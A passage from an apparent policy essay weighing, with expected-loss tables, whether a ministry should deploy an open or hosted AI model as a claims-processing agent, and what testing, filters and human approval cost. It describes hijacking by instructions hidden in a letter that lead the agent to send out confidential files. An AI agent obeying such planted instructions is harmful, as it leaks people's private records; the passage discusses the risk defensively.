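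The main danger is hijacking, in which a criminal hides instructions in a letter to make the agent send out confidential files. This would cost the ministry €40 million. Suppose the yearly chance of it is 1 percent with the hosted model and 12 percent with the open one, the same ratio that the American government found for older DeepSeek models. There is also a 5 percent chance that an export order makes the hosted model unavailable, which would cost €10 million. For another €1 million, the local firm could cut the open model's chance of being hijacked to 3 percent by adding filters and stricter controls.

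| Option | Price (€ million) | Expected loss (€ million) | Total (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model as downloaded | 0.4 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Open model with added safeguards | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Hosted model | 6.0 | 0.9 | 6.9 |

Without test results, the ministry might assume that both models have a 1 percent risk. The safeguards would then look like a waste, because they would cost €1 million and prevent at most €0.4 million in expected losses. A shared hijacking test would reveal the difference in risk, and the ministry would choose the protected model over the bare open one. If the test cost €500,000 and 20 governments split the bill, each would pay €25,000.

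The hosted model is the best choice only if a breach would cost more than about €255 million, as it might if the agent could read the whole population's tax records. Requiring every public body to buy the safest model would therefore waste money in most offices, as would requiring the cheapest.

The ministry's contract could require the complete system, including the local firm's filters, to pass the test before the ministry pays and again after every major update. The contract should also require the supplier to name the underlying model. *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports that regulators worry about companies adopting software without realizing that it relies on Chinese AI. The same clause would help a buyer of American models find out whether two supposedly independent products share a weakness.

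If neither supplier cooperates, the ministry can still download the open model, have a testing institute examine it, and then run it on the ministry's own machines. It can let the agent read only one claim at a time and have an employee approve everything the agent sends. A hijacked agent could then leak one person's file instead of everyone's. If this reduced the cost of a breach to €1 million but required €3 million in extra staff time, the total would be about €3.5 million. That is more than the ministry would pay with a cooperative supplier, but less than for either original offer. The ministry has fewer options with the hosted model, which it can test only as a customer, without seeing how the company trained it or what happens inside the company's laboratory.

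None of this protects the country from a criminal who uses the same open model to attack a hospital. A safeguard against helping with biological weapons also saves the ministry nothing, so the ministry doesn't consider it. The government as a whole could refuse to buy from any developer that hasn't published tests for such dangers. Chinese laboratories would have some reason to care, because Asia Society found that a growing share of their revenue comes from abroad. But the threat works only on paid services, because a developer earns nothing from a ministry that downloads the weights for free.
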